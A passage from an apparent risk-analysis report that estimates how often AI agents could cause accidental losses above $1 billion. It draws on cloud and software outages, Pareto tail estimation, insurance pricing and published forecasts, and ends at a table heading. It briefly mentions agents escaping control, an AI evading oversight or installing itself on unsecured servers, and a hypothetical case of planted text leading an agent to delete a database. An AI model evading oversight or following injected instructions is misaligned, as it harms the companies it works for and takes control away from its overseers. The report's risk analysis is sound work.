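According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software had never tried to read it. The new rules required a specific value there. When the software tried to read that value, it went beyond the memory it was allowed to use and crashed the computer. An automatic check had passed the file because the checking program was written on the assumption that all 21 would be supplied.

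CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others could not restart, and staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total.

Delta Air Lines, which canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, had the best-documented loss. In an SEC filing, Delta reported $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel, for a net loss of $500 million. Delta has sued CrowdStrike, which disputes its responsibility for the airline's slow recovery. Even if Delta's own systems caused much of the loss, the incident as a whole almost certainly cost more than $100 million.

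Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, used a model to estimate that the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, lost a total of $5.4 billion. The model combined information about which companies used the software with assumptions about what an interruption costs in each industry. An error in those assumptions would affect the estimate for many companies at once, but actual losses would be below $1 billion only if the estimate were more than five times too high.

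### The AWS outage of October 2025

The third failure began in AWS's automation for DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. Late on October 19, 2025, programs could no longer find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in the company's large Northern Virginia region. AWS's own account gives this sequence:

1. One program regularly produced plans that listed the working addresses for DynamoDB. Three copies of a second program applied the plans independently, so that one could fail without stopping the others.
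2. One copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, that was no longer true.
3. Meanwhile, another copy had applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
4. The slow copy replaced the new plan with its old one. The cleanup then deleted that plan, which removed every address for the service.
5. The deletion left the system in a state that the automation could not repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

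Customers could reach the database again after about three hours, but services that depended on it did not recover until the following afternoon. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that the outage affected thousands of enterprises. The failure came from the way the three copies interacted, although they were meant to make the system more reliable. Agents that work in parallel on the same database or server could cause similar conflicts, even if each agent's actions are reasonable individually.

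Only estimates of the total losses exist. Parametrix estimated that US companies lost between $500 million and $650 million. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, put insured losses between $38 million and $581 million. CyberCube's range is wide partly because many policies pay only after an outage has lasted several hours.

| Case | Attacker | Reach | Measured or reported loss | Modeled loss |
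|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Yes | One company, about 106 million people | $190 million settlement, plus response costs | None needed |
| UniSuper, 2024 | No | One company, more than 600,000 members | Not published | None |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | About 8.5 million computers | $500 million at Delta | $5.4 billion at large US companies |
| AWS, 2025 | No | Thousands of companies | Not published | $500 million to $650 million at US companies |

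Of the three failures that involved no attacker, only CrowdStrike is known to have passed $100 million in measured losses. If modeled losses are included, AWS also passes $100 million and CrowdStrike passes $1 billion. The table includes these cases because they are famous and well documented, so they show how large such losses can be but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

### How often outages happen

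The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers, surveys their operators every year. Donnellan and colleagues report that 50% of 754 operators had an outage in the previous three years, down from 74% in the 2020 survey. Most of the outages were minor. Operators rated 10% of them as serious or severe, which means about one operator in 20 had an outage at that level.

In a smaller group of 94 respondents, 20% put the cost of their latest major outage above $1 million, 37% between $100,000 and $1 million, and 43% below $100,000. With so few answers, the 20% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The costs also include lost opportunities and damage to reputation, so the share with a direct loss above $1 million is probably smaller.

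If the 20% applies to every operator that had an outage, 10% of operators had one costing more than $1 million in three years, a chance of roughly 3.5% a year. But the number of operators that answered the cost question suggests that only those with at least a "significant" outage did so. They made up 28% of operators with an outage, so the chance would be about 0.9% a year. Both figures assume that no operator had more than one such outage and that the risk was constant.

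Even the lower figure is high compared with the trading rate calculated earlier, but many other businesses depend on the equipment that data center operators run. Power failures also caused 45% of their latest serious outages, which have little to do with an agent that manages software. Of 98 operators with an outage, 87% thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, which is more relevant here.

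Uptime's examples of severe outages in 2025 include four that began with software or configuration errors, at Barclays, Microsoft, AWS and Cloudflare. Three others were ransomware attacks. Two of those attacks had the largest published losses, an estimated £1.9 billion at the carmaker Jaguar and £300 million in lost sales at the retailer Marks & Spencer. Accidents can stop as many services as attacks, but companies often recover from them faster because no one is trying to prevent the repair.

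### One fault, thousands of customers

The CrowdStrike and AWS failures were costly because many companies depended on each supplier. No single company is known to have lost $1 billion from the CrowdStrike update. The modeled total exceeds $1 billion only because losses with a common cause count as one incident.

The harm from data breaches can be just as concentrated. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found 1,969 breaches in US government filings from the first half of 2026, affecting at least 343 million people. One attack on Canvas, software that schools use to manage courses, affected nearly 80% of those people.

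NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, caused nearly a fifth of the $18 billion in losses covered by the Cyentia Institute's study of extreme incidents. The institute's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* puts the median cost of extreme incidents involving several organizations at $90 million. Dependence on suppliers seems to be growing. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest report, up from 30% a year earlier, though some of that increase may come from Verizon's broader data collection.

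Only 39% of the operators in Uptime's 2026 survey included systemic risk from third parties in their assessments, and only 18% had insurance against cloud providers' outages.

Agents create the same kind of dependence, both on shared models and on the few products that connect them to companies' systems. The bank outages of November 2026, which a US senator's office linked to badly implemented security patches, show that several institutions can also have outages within days of each other when they respond to the same problem.

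The damage from a faulty model update would probably vary more between companies than the damage from CrowdStrike's update, which crashed nearly every computer that loaded it. An agent's mistake does serious harm only where the company's systems allow it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents did almost no damage once the researchers removed the hazard. A faulty model update might therefore cause large losses at companies that give agents more permissions than they need, and none at most others.

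Such a fault could also take longer to notice. CrowdStrike learned of its fault almost immediately because millions of computers crashed, but agents that occasionally deleted the wrong files or paid the wrong supplier could continue for weeks before anyone connected the cases. Withdrawing the agents' update would stop new errors, but each company would still have to find and repair the old ones.

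## Calculating the chance of a large loss

No agent is known to have caused a $1 billion loss by accident, so an analyst has to work out the yearly chance of one from smaller losses. The calculation has five steps:

1. Count the incidents above $1 million that became public in a year.
2. Multiply by the reporting factor, to include those that didn't.
3. Multiply by the expected growth in exposure, adjusted for any change in the risk per task.
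4. Multiply by the share of million-dollar incidents that also exceed the larger threshold.
5. Convert the expected number into a probability with the Poisson formula.

In symbols, with *x* as the larger threshold:

expected losses above *x* = recorded incidents × reporting factor × growth × share above *x*

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−expected losses above *x*)

In an illustrative year with one recorded million-dollar incident, a reporting factor of ten and no growth, agents cause ten such incidents. If one in 126 of them exceeds $1 billion, the expected number above $1 billion is 0.079 and the chance of at least one is 7.6%. The first two inputs resemble those for 2026, for which the evidence supports one incident above $1 million and the assumed reporting factor for such losses ranges from 3 to 100. The one-in-126 share is harder to justify because it applies to losses far larger than those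 from any confirmed agent incident.

### The Pareto tail

The simplest rule for heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution, which sets the rate at any threshold from the rate at a lower one:

rate above *x* = rate above $1 million × (*x* / $1 million)^−*a*

The exponent *a* is the tail index, and a lower value means a heavier tail. Each tenfold increase in the loss divides the rate by the same number, which is 10 if *a* is 1, about 5 if *a* is 0.7, and about 3 if *a* is 0.5. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes three tenfold increases, so a small difference in *a* has a large effect on the rate of $1 billion losses. The table applies three values of *a* to the ten incidents a year in the illustrative case.

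| Tail index *a* | Expected losses above $100 million | Chance of at least one | Expected losses above $1 billion | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 63% | 0.32 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 33% | 0.079 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 0.010 | 1.0% |

Estimates of *a* from losses in related fields mostly fall in or near this range. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking and 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports values below 1 for cyber losses from 2008 to 2020, regardless of business sector. The Cyentia figures on breach costs imply similar values. At companies with revenue below $100 million, half of known losses exceeded $357,000 and 5% exceeded $9.1 million. The share of losses above the threshold fell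 tenfold as the threshold rose about 25-fold, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.7. The same calculation for companies with revenue above $10 billion gives 0.5.

When *a* is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has an infinite mean. Real losses are finite, but the average of the recorded losses still never settles, because occasionally a new loss outweighs most of the earlier ones combined. An insurer that multiplied the number of incidents by their average cost so far would usually set its price too low.

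An analyst can't estimate *a* directly from public cases, because larger losses are more likely to become public. US trading firms had three recorded malfunctions that cost more than $1 million, one of which cost more than $100 million. If that record were complete, the 3-to-1 ratio would give an *a* of 0.24, and a billion-dollar loss would be more likely than not in every year of the illustrative case. If the public record contains only one in 20 of the malfunctions that cost more than $1 million, the true ratio is closer to 60 to 1 and *a* is about 0.9.

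### Why a few losses can't settle the tail index

The standard way to estimate *a* is the Hill method, which uses the logarithms of the largest losses. In its simplest form, for *n* losses above $1 million:

*a* = *n* / sum of ln(loss / $1 million)

Suppose agents had caused three known losses, of $2 million, $4 million and $10 million. The natural logarithms of these losses, in millions of dollars, add up to 4.38, so the estimate is 3/4.38, or 0.68. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 1.65. If there were ten incidents a year costing at least $1 million each, the chance of a billion-dollar loss in a year would be 98% at the low end of that interval and 0.01% at the high end.

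The error shrinks with the square root of the number of losses, so narrowing the interval to about 20% either side takes roughly 100 losses above $1 million. Even then, an estimate of 0.7 would put the chance of a billion-dollar loss between 3% and 19%. Chen and Wang suggest using only the largest 1% to 5% of a sample, since the rule may not hold for ordinary losses. Getting 100 usable losses would then require a sample of 2,000 to 10,000.

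Banks have far more loss data than there is for agents, and they still can't always tell whether the tail index *a* is above or below 1. In the banking study that Chen and Wang cite, six of the eight estimates were below 1, but only two were significantly below it. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) gives a more general limit. With *N* observations from a Pareto distribution, an analyst can't reliably estimate the average size of losses much rarer than one in *N*. Agents have no record comparable to the banks', so their tail index has to come from other fields.

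### Where a cap bends the curve

Real losses have an upper limit, which the Pareto rule leaves out. A trading agent that can't borrow can't lose more than its wallet holds, and a wholesaler with $50 million in assets can't lose $1 billion of its own money. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) point out in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that a firm's capitalization bounds its losses. They explain that the bound is hard to see in data because a capped and an uncapped tail look almost the same until losses come close to the cap, and few recorded losses do.

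The several ways to build in a cap give different answers. The table uses the illustrative case with *a* = 0.7 and a cap of $2 billion.

| Treatment of the cap | Chance of a loss above $100 million | Chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 33% | 7.6% |
| Any larger loss stops at exactly $2 billion | 33% | 7.6% |
| Taleb and Cirillo's gradual bend | 32% | 6.1% |
| Losses above $2 billion removed and the rest scaled up | 30% | 3.0% |

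The second row suits a company that can lose no more than it has, because a disaster that would have cost more still takes everything. The last row suits a control that prevents the largest failures altogether. A cap of $2 billion hardly affects the chance of a $100 million loss in any row, so caps matter mostly for the highest threshold.

An incident's total loss can exceed the cap on any one company's loss. If an agent at a payments firm sends customers' money to the wrong accounts, the customers can lose more than the firm is worth. Losses with a common cause also count as one incident, so a fault in a widely used model could cause a $1 billion incident if 1,000 companies each lost $1 million. Caps should therefore bend the curve most for accidents inside a single company, and much less for failures at a shared supplier.

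### Updating the rate with new evidence

Analysts usually use gamma-Poisson updating to revise an estimated incident rate after each year, whether or not an incident occurred. A gamma distribution describes the uncertainty about the true rate λ, as if the analyst had already observed *r* events in *T* exposure-years. Its mean is *r*/*T*. An exposure-year is the amount of agent use in one fixed reference year.

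The gamma distribution gives each possible λ a weight proportional to λ^(*r*−1) × exp(−*T*λ). Under the Poisson model, the probability of seeing *k* events in *t* further exposure-years is proportional to λ^*k* × exp(−*t*λ). Multiplying the two gives λ^(*r*+*k*−1) × exp(−(*T*+*t*)λ), which is another gamma distribution. All the algebra therefore reduces to adding the new record to the imaginary one:

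new rate = (*r* + *k*) / (*T* + *t*)

A starting estimate of one event in 20 exposure-years gives a rate of 0.05 a year. Two more exposure-years without an event lower the estimate by 9%, to 1/22, or 0.045. If one event occurs in those two years, the estimate instead rises by 82%, to 2/22, or 0.091. The event changes the estimate more because a rate of 0.05 would normally produce two years without one.

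The size of the imaginary record matters as much as its average. A starting point of five events in 100 exposure-years also gives a rate of 0.05, but one event in the next two exposure-years would raise it only to 0.059. An analyst should therefore state how much evidence the starting rate represents. Srivastava and Sah propose starting from base rates for the relevant field and refining them as a company collects its own incident data.

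When use grows, the risk per calendar year can rise even as the estimated risk per unit of use falls, because later years contain more exposure. Suppose use doubles every year after the reference year. The next two calendar years contain 2 + 4 = 6 exposure-years, and if no events occur in them, the estimated rate falls to 1/26, or 0.038, per exposure-year. But the third calendar year contains eight exposure-years, so the expected number of events in it is 0.31, about six times the 0.05 in the reference year.

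If use grows by a factor of *g* each year, the coming year will contain *g* − 1 times as much exposure as all earlier years combined. It will contain the same amount if use doubles each year, and twice as much if use triples. Several years without a large loss are therefore weak evidence about the coming year.

### Weighting the older kinds of automation

An analyst can estimate the starting rate from trading algorithms, office bots and cloud systems by giving each class a weight between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the agents in question, then multiplying both its events and its exposure by that weight. This doesn't change the class's rate, but a lower weight makes the class count as less evidence. Averaging the rates would be a mistake because they have different denominators and different gaps in reporting, and a class with three events would have as much influence as one with thousands.

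The table calculates the chance of losses above $1 million per company-year. The weights are assumptions. Trading software gets the higher weight because it acts with a firm's own authority at machine speed. Data center operators get a low weight because many of their outages are power failures.

| Evidence | Events | Exposure | Weight | Weighted events | Weighted exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
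| Trading malfunctions | 3 | 1,540 firm-years | 0.1 | 0.30 | 154 |
| Data center outages | About 21 | 2,262 operator-years | 0.02 | 0.42 | 45 |
| Office bots (RPA) | No count | No measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.72 | 199 |

The result is 0.72 events in 199 company-years, or 0.36% a year. Swapping the two weights raises the rate to 0.84%. Correcting the trading count for underreporting has a much larger effect. If the public record includes only one in 20 trading malfunctions, the count rises from three to 60 and the combined rate rises to 3.2%. Analysts should therefore correct each class for missing incidents before debating how similar it is to autonomous agents.

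The weighted totals can go directly into gamma-Poisson updating. Because the weights are low, good data on agents would soon outweigh the older data. An insurer that followed 200 companies with agents for one year and learned of every loss would gain as much evidence as both older classes provide together.

Office bots have a weight of zero in this calculation only because nobody has counted their large losses. Cloud and cyber losses are more useful for choosing the tail index than for setting the rate.

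### Losses with a shared cause

The calculation so far treats incidents as independent, but Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for more than 80% of business deployments. They also report that most developers keep a second provider as a backup, which helps if a model becomes unavailable but not if it keeps running and deletes the wrong files. Buying software from a second vendor may not help either. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes, in discussing insurers' own software, that using several vendors doesn't spread the risk if their products share an underlying model.

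Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, model this with a single switch. In most years the switch is off and customers' losses are independent. With probability *q* it is on, and every customer faces the higher average loss of a shared failure. If the average loss per customer is *m*₀ with the switch off and *m*₁ with it on, then as the number of customers grows:

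variance of the average loss → *q*(1 − *q*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)²

The variance does not shrink to zero as an insurer takes on more customers, as it would if losses were independent. In the paper's illustrative figures, *q* is 1% and a shared failure costs each customer $50,000. For 100,000 customers, the expected loss is $50 million a year, but the insurer would have no shared loss in 99 years out of 100 and a $5 billion loss in the other.

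Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work for the Federal Reserve but do not write on its behalf, reach the same result in a different way in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They add a second danger, in which one agent's failure spreads to others that rely on its output. Dividing agents into separate groups can stop this spread, but it does not reduce the loss from a fault that every group shares. Their numbers are also illustrative, and they describe fitting the model to real data as the main unsolved problem.

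An analyst can include shared failures in the main calculation by adding their expected number to the expected number of separate incidents before the last step. With a 1% yearly chance of a shared failure costing more than $1 billion, the illustrative chance rises from 7.6% to 8.6% if *a* is 0.7, and doubles from 1% to 2% if *a* is 1. An analyst who thinks ordinary accidents have a fairly thin tail should therefore spend more effort on shared failures.

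Smaller incidents can also cluster. In *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, Gomes (2026) models the cost of heavy users to companies that sell AI subscriptions. Gomes warns that the Poisson model rarely fits usage data because the counts vary too much, and suggests the negative binomial distribution instead. The Poisson model also becomes a negative binomial when a gamma distribution describes the uncertainty about its rate.

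### How underwriters estimate losses without claims

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but agents have hardly any claims history. Trout and colleagues propose multiplying severity, probability and exposure, then adjusting for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of shared failures. They would estimate severity from similar incidents without AI, such as an employee leaking data, and from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do as much damage as possible. They would estimate probability from tests of how often the agent fails on realistic tasks.

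Such tests measure the current system, whereas claims from two years ago may involve agents that nobody uses any more. But a test can only measure failures in the situations its designers include, so a test that leaves out the customer's own shared databases and overly broad access keys could miss most of the risk.

Xu and colleagues quantify the risk of individual tasks. They collected 31 public losses as reference points for severity, from an $812 award over an Air Canada chatbot's wrong advice to a projected $2.3 billion from the cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. Most of the examples they list, including Knight Capital and Capital One, involved no AI. They use these cases only to check the scale of losses, not to estimate how often agents cause them. Their simulation assumes the following values.

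| Kind of task | Assumed chance of failure per task | Assumed average loss from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 |
| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 |

The failure rates come from published benchmarks, where a failed task usually harms nobody. They can't serve as incident rates, because a 15% chance of losing $501,000 would mean an expected loss of about $75,000 every time an agent did a financial task.

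In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent changes a live database without a trial run. The amount at stake is $29,200 and the estimated chance of failure is 22%, for an expected loss of $6,453. The premium is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss, mainly because the formula adds 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 risk labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't validate the dollar amounts.

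The assumed distribution of losses matters even more than the averages. Xu and colleagues use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. For financial tasks, their settings put about 11% of losses above $1 million. Of those, one in 12,000 would exceed $100 million and one in 37 million would exceed $1 billion. Under the Pareto rule with *a* at 0.7, one in 25 would exceed $100 million and one in 126 would exceed $1 billion. The lognormal settings imply that one in 17 million financial failures would cause a loss as large as Knight Capital's, which is one of the paper's anchors.

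This matters little for the paper's main purpose, comparing ways of pricing small policies. The paper's default policy limit is 80% of the value at risk, or about $200,000 for the average financial customer. But the same settings are unsuitable for estimating the chance of a very large loss.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates companies buying cover for AI losses, has a related weakness. It multiplies losses by 12 once a risk score passes a set level. That factor of 12 is probably the assumption that matters most for the largest losses, but the paper's sensitivity analysis keeps it fixed while varying the insurer's pricing multiplier from 2.65 to 3.25.

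Real insurers don't have to settle the question, because policy limits cap what they pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists AI liability policies with limits of $25 million and $50 million, and reports no public product that covers a failure hitting many insurers' customers at once. The limits will also distort future claims data. A $1 billion loss under a $50 million policy produces a $50 million claim, so a curve fitted to claims alone would show a cap that the losses don't have.

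### Whether the result is falsely precise

A figure such as 7.6% looks more exact than its inputs allow. One remedy is to publish the range and identify which inputs cause it. The table shows the effect of changing one input of the illustrative case at a time.

| Input | Central value | Range | Yearly chance of a $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents above $1 million | 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 (95% interval for a count of one) | 0.2% to 36% |
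| Reporting factor | 10 | 3 to 100 (assumed) | 2.4% to 55% |
| Growth in incidents | None | Half to 4.5 times (assumed) | 3.9% to 30% |
| Tail index *a* | 0.7 | 1 to 0.5 (from related fields) | 1.0% to 27% |
| Cap on losses | None | Losses above $2 billion removed | 3.0% to 7.6% |
| Shared failure above $1 billion | None | Up to 1% a year (assumed) | 7.6% to 8.6% |

The upper figure for growth matches the rise in recorded accidents between 2025 and 2026, which was at least 4.5-fold. The count has the widest interval, but a few more years of records would narrow it. The reporting factor and the tail index each change the expected number of billion-dollar losses about 30-fold, and time alone will not resolve either. The tail index has a larger effect at higher thresholds. It changes the expected number of losses above $100 million only tenfold, so the reporting factor matters more there, but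 it changes the number above $10 billion 100-fold and matters most at that threshold.

The chance ranges from 0.15%, with the reporting factor, growth and tail index all at their low values, to near certainty with all three at their high values. That range is too wide to be useful, but the existing record makes its upper end unlikely. A reporting factor of 100 and an *a* of 0.5 would mean ten losses above $100 million in the current year. If half of such losses became public, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. If only one in five did, the chance would be 14%.

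We can use the same check to weigh the three values of *a*. If they are equally likely at first, the average chance of a billion-dollar loss is 12%. Suppose the reporting factor is 10 above $1 million and 2 above $100 million. A year with no recorded loss above $100 million then makes the heavier tails somewhat less likely, and the average falls to 10%. For the illustrative case, an estimate of about 10%, with a plausible range of 1% to 50%, is fairer than 7.6%.

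Rough estimates made with little data can still be useful. Trout and colleagues give the example of early nuclear power, where insurers put the rate of serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years and a government report put it at one in 20,000. The two figures differ by a factor of 50, enough to change what a sensible operator would do, and a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. This is only one success, however, and insurers have also made bad estimates.

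An estimate made without a calculation still depends on assumptions. For example, someone might accept one recorded million-dollar incident a year, no growth and a tail index of 0.7. If they put the yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss below 1%, they must also believe that nearly four in five million-dollar incidents are already public.

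## Published forecasts of costly AI incidents

Several groups have published probabilities for very costly AI incidents, but none covers exactly the event estimated above, an agent accident with a direct loss of more than $1 billion. The estimate for the illustrative case was a yearly chance of about 10%, with a plausible range of 1% to 50%. Most of the published forecasts also cover deaths, attacks or AI systems other than agents, so their probabilities can't be compared without first checking which incidents each one counts.

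### What each forecast would count

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). In its ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, respondents estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon, so the forecast covers much more than operational failures.

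The threshold of 50 deaths is also far easier to reach than the threshold of $100 billion, and treating the two as equal implies $2 billion per death. One airliner crash could kill 50 people, whereas even the CrowdStrike outage cost large US companies only about $5.4 billion, according to Parametrix's model.

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that any user can write, has a market that uses a very different exchange rate between deaths and dollars. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* counts each death as $10 million. The market covers single events that would not have happened without an advanced AI model. Cyberattacks count if AI leads them and they would be impossible without it. Under that rule, the hijacked AI tool in the $6.3 billion Binance theft would not be enough by itself for a Yes.

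The market's author excludes ordinary software bugs, simple single-purpose models and most stock market swings, including temporary crashes like the one in 2010. The author told one trader that the market could still resolve Yes if someone failed to supervise an AI as a contract required.

A third forecast has a lower threshold and a less clearly defined cause. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident...* concerns damage above $100 million in 2026. Its rules, written by an AI, define loss of control as an AI system evading oversight, acting autonomously in harmful ways, or operating in ways its developers did not intend. The last criterion could cover an ordinary accident such as the PocketOS deletion, if it were expensive enough. One trader seems to have had a more dramatic event in mind, commenting that such an incident would imply an AI able to install itself permanently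 on unsecured servers. Traders who interpret the rules differently can give different probabilities even if they agree about the risk.

| Forecast | Threshold | Attacks | AI systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Included | Any, including military and transport systems |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 deaths | $1 billion, with $10 million per death | Included if AI leads them | Advanced models only |
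| Manifold, loss of control | $100 million | Human misuse excluded | Any that escapes control |
| Manifold, major company | $1 billion, bankruptcy or a halved market value | Excluded | Models that can run commands or code |
| Calculation in the previous section | $1 billion in direct loss | Excluded | Agents |

### How exclusions narrow a question

The fourth row comes closest to the calculation. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* requires a company worth more than $10 billion to suffer damage from an agent that its own staff started without meaning harm. The agent must also take the harmful action itself, so damage from faulty code that it wrote but a person approved and released doesn't count. The author added this exclusion after a trader asked about a bug from Claude Code that cost $1 billion.

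The two exclusions could remove most of the large losses that involve AI. In a hypothetical set of ten such losses at large companies, attackers might cause four and a person might have approved the faulty code in three others, leaving only three that count. At that ratio, if 0.2 such losses were expected each year, the chance of at least one in a year would be 18%, but the chance of at least one that counts would be only 6%.

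Some cases would still be hard to classify. Suppose an attacker planted text instructing a company's own agent to delete a database, and the agent did so. The instruction was malicious, though the staff who started the agent meant no harm. Under the rules, an incident can count however closely the agent followed instructions, as long as those instructions were not meant to be harmful, which suggests that this case would resolve No.

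The market covers some incidents that the calculation does not, because it would also resolve Yes if the incident bankrupted the company or cut its market value to half of its lowest earlier level in 2026, whatever the direct loss. For example, an agent that leaked a firm's customer records might do $50 million of direct damage and still halve the share price.

*Propel AI hands-on session* (Potts, 2025), a handout for a forecasting workshop at Stanford University, includes a claim that separates accidents from misuse. The claim is that before January 1, 2030, an autonomous AI will have caused harm costing over $1 billion in at least one incident, and that its actions "were not the result of deliberate guidance by humans". It measures harm only in dollars, not deaths. Participants were to score the claim from 0 to 100 and could revise it first, but the handout contains no scores, so the claim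 is an example of wording and not a forecast.

Even this wording does not define "autonomous" or say whether a fall in share prices counts as a cost. Three of the four pieces of evidence in the handout concern share prices, including a brief plunge in United Airlines stock in 2008 after Google News put a new date on an old bankruptcy story. Someone who counted such swings would give a much higher score than someone who counted only direct losses.

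### Totals and predictions without a threshold

Other forecasts add up harm from many events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of forecasts by four AI models. Part of the dashboard covers cumulative harm from incidents, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage (equivalent to $2.2 million per death). A thousand incidents of $220 million each would reach the dollar threshold, even though none cost $1 billion.

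In a survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks over the years 2025 to 2030. One level covers financial losses of $1 million to $100 million, and the next covers $100 million to $10 billion. These bands would suit the thresholds used here, but the question does not specify whether the harm must come from one incident.

The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. In LEAP's forecasts, the median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Respondents expected much of the increase to come from AI-enabled deception, which could mean a very large number of small frauds.

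Two widely reported predictions have no dollar threshold. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that many AI industry insiders in October 2026 expected a major event within six to 12 months. Industry officials thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said it does not treat the scenarios in its preparedness exercises as inevitable. Insiders may know about unreleased models, but nobody will be able to score their prediction without a rule for what counts as "major".

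The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted in February, without giving a probability, that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its main example is a model that misreads electricity demand and cuts off part of the grid, which need not involve an agent. Gartner also blames a "well-intentioned engineer" or a misplaced decimal as readily as the AI. It has a commercial reason to make striking predictions, since the announcement promotes its reports and security conferences.

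### The published probabilities

The table gives the latest figures found for each forecast. The Manifold prices come from stored copies of the pages and may have changed a lot since.

| Forecast | Date | Forecasters | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, experts | May–June 2026 | Median expert | To the end of 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP, superforecasters | May–June 2026 | Median superforecaster | To the end of 2050 | 70% |
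| LEAP, public | May–June 2026 | Members of the public | To the end of 2050 | 35% |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 deaths | October 30, 2025 | 71 traders | To the end of 2026 | 25% |
| Same market | October 30, 2025 | 71 traders | To the end of 2030 | 71% |
| Manifold, loss of control | May 9, 2026 | 26 traders | 2026 | 25% |
| Manifold, major company | April 19, 2026 | 7 traders | 2026 | 21% |

The comparison leaves out Metaculus question 7814, which concerns 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032.

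LEAP's forecasters were the most carefully selected, but their forecasts have the weakest test of accuracy. If no such event happens, nobody can confirm that until 2051. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that an event would come by 2031, and 50% by 2035, assuming that one occurs. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance that an event occurs at all gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These results are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

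Manifold's traders get an answer sooner but have little at stake. Trading in the major-company market totaled 922 units of play money, less than the 1,000 that the site offers a new user, so one person could have moved the price substantially. That market's creator has promised not to trade but will resolve it at their own discretion, using only evidence that people post in the comments before it closes. The $1 billion market's creator has also promised not to bet and will judge unclear cases personally.

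Some of the prices are hard to reconcile. On October 30, 2025, the $1 billion market implied an 8% chance of a qualifying event by the end of the year. If none had yet occurred, that is equivalent to 39% a year, but the same market implied only an 18% chance for the whole of 2026. Traders may have left an old price uncorrected or thought that an earlier event could still qualify. Manifold's traders put the chance by the end of 2026 at 34% in July 2025 and 25% in October, but their figure for the end of 2030 was 71% both times.

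Prices in the two markets limited to 2026 should also have fallen as the year went on. If the risk stayed constant and no qualifying event had occurred, the April price of the major-company market would imply a chance of about 2% for the period from December 5 to the end of the year, and the May price of the loss-of-control market would imply about 3%. OpenAI's agents clearly escaped control in 2026, but the known cost of the company's review is well below $100 million.

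Only one comparable question has an outcome. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B...*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it resolved No. This is little evidence of their skill, since a forecast of 20% would also have favored No.

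### Whether the forecasts fit the calculation

Forecasts for different periods are easier to compare as yearly chances. If *P* is the chance of at least one event over *t* years and the risk is constant, the expected number of events per year is −ln(1 − *P*)/*t*, which the Poisson formula converts into a yearly chance. For the multi-year Manifold market, each year's chance is the difference between successive prices divided by the chance that no event has happened before that year. The calculated figures use the illustrative rate of ten incidents a year above $1 million.

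| Forecast | Yearly chance it implies | Calculated chance at the same dollar threshold |
|---|---|---|
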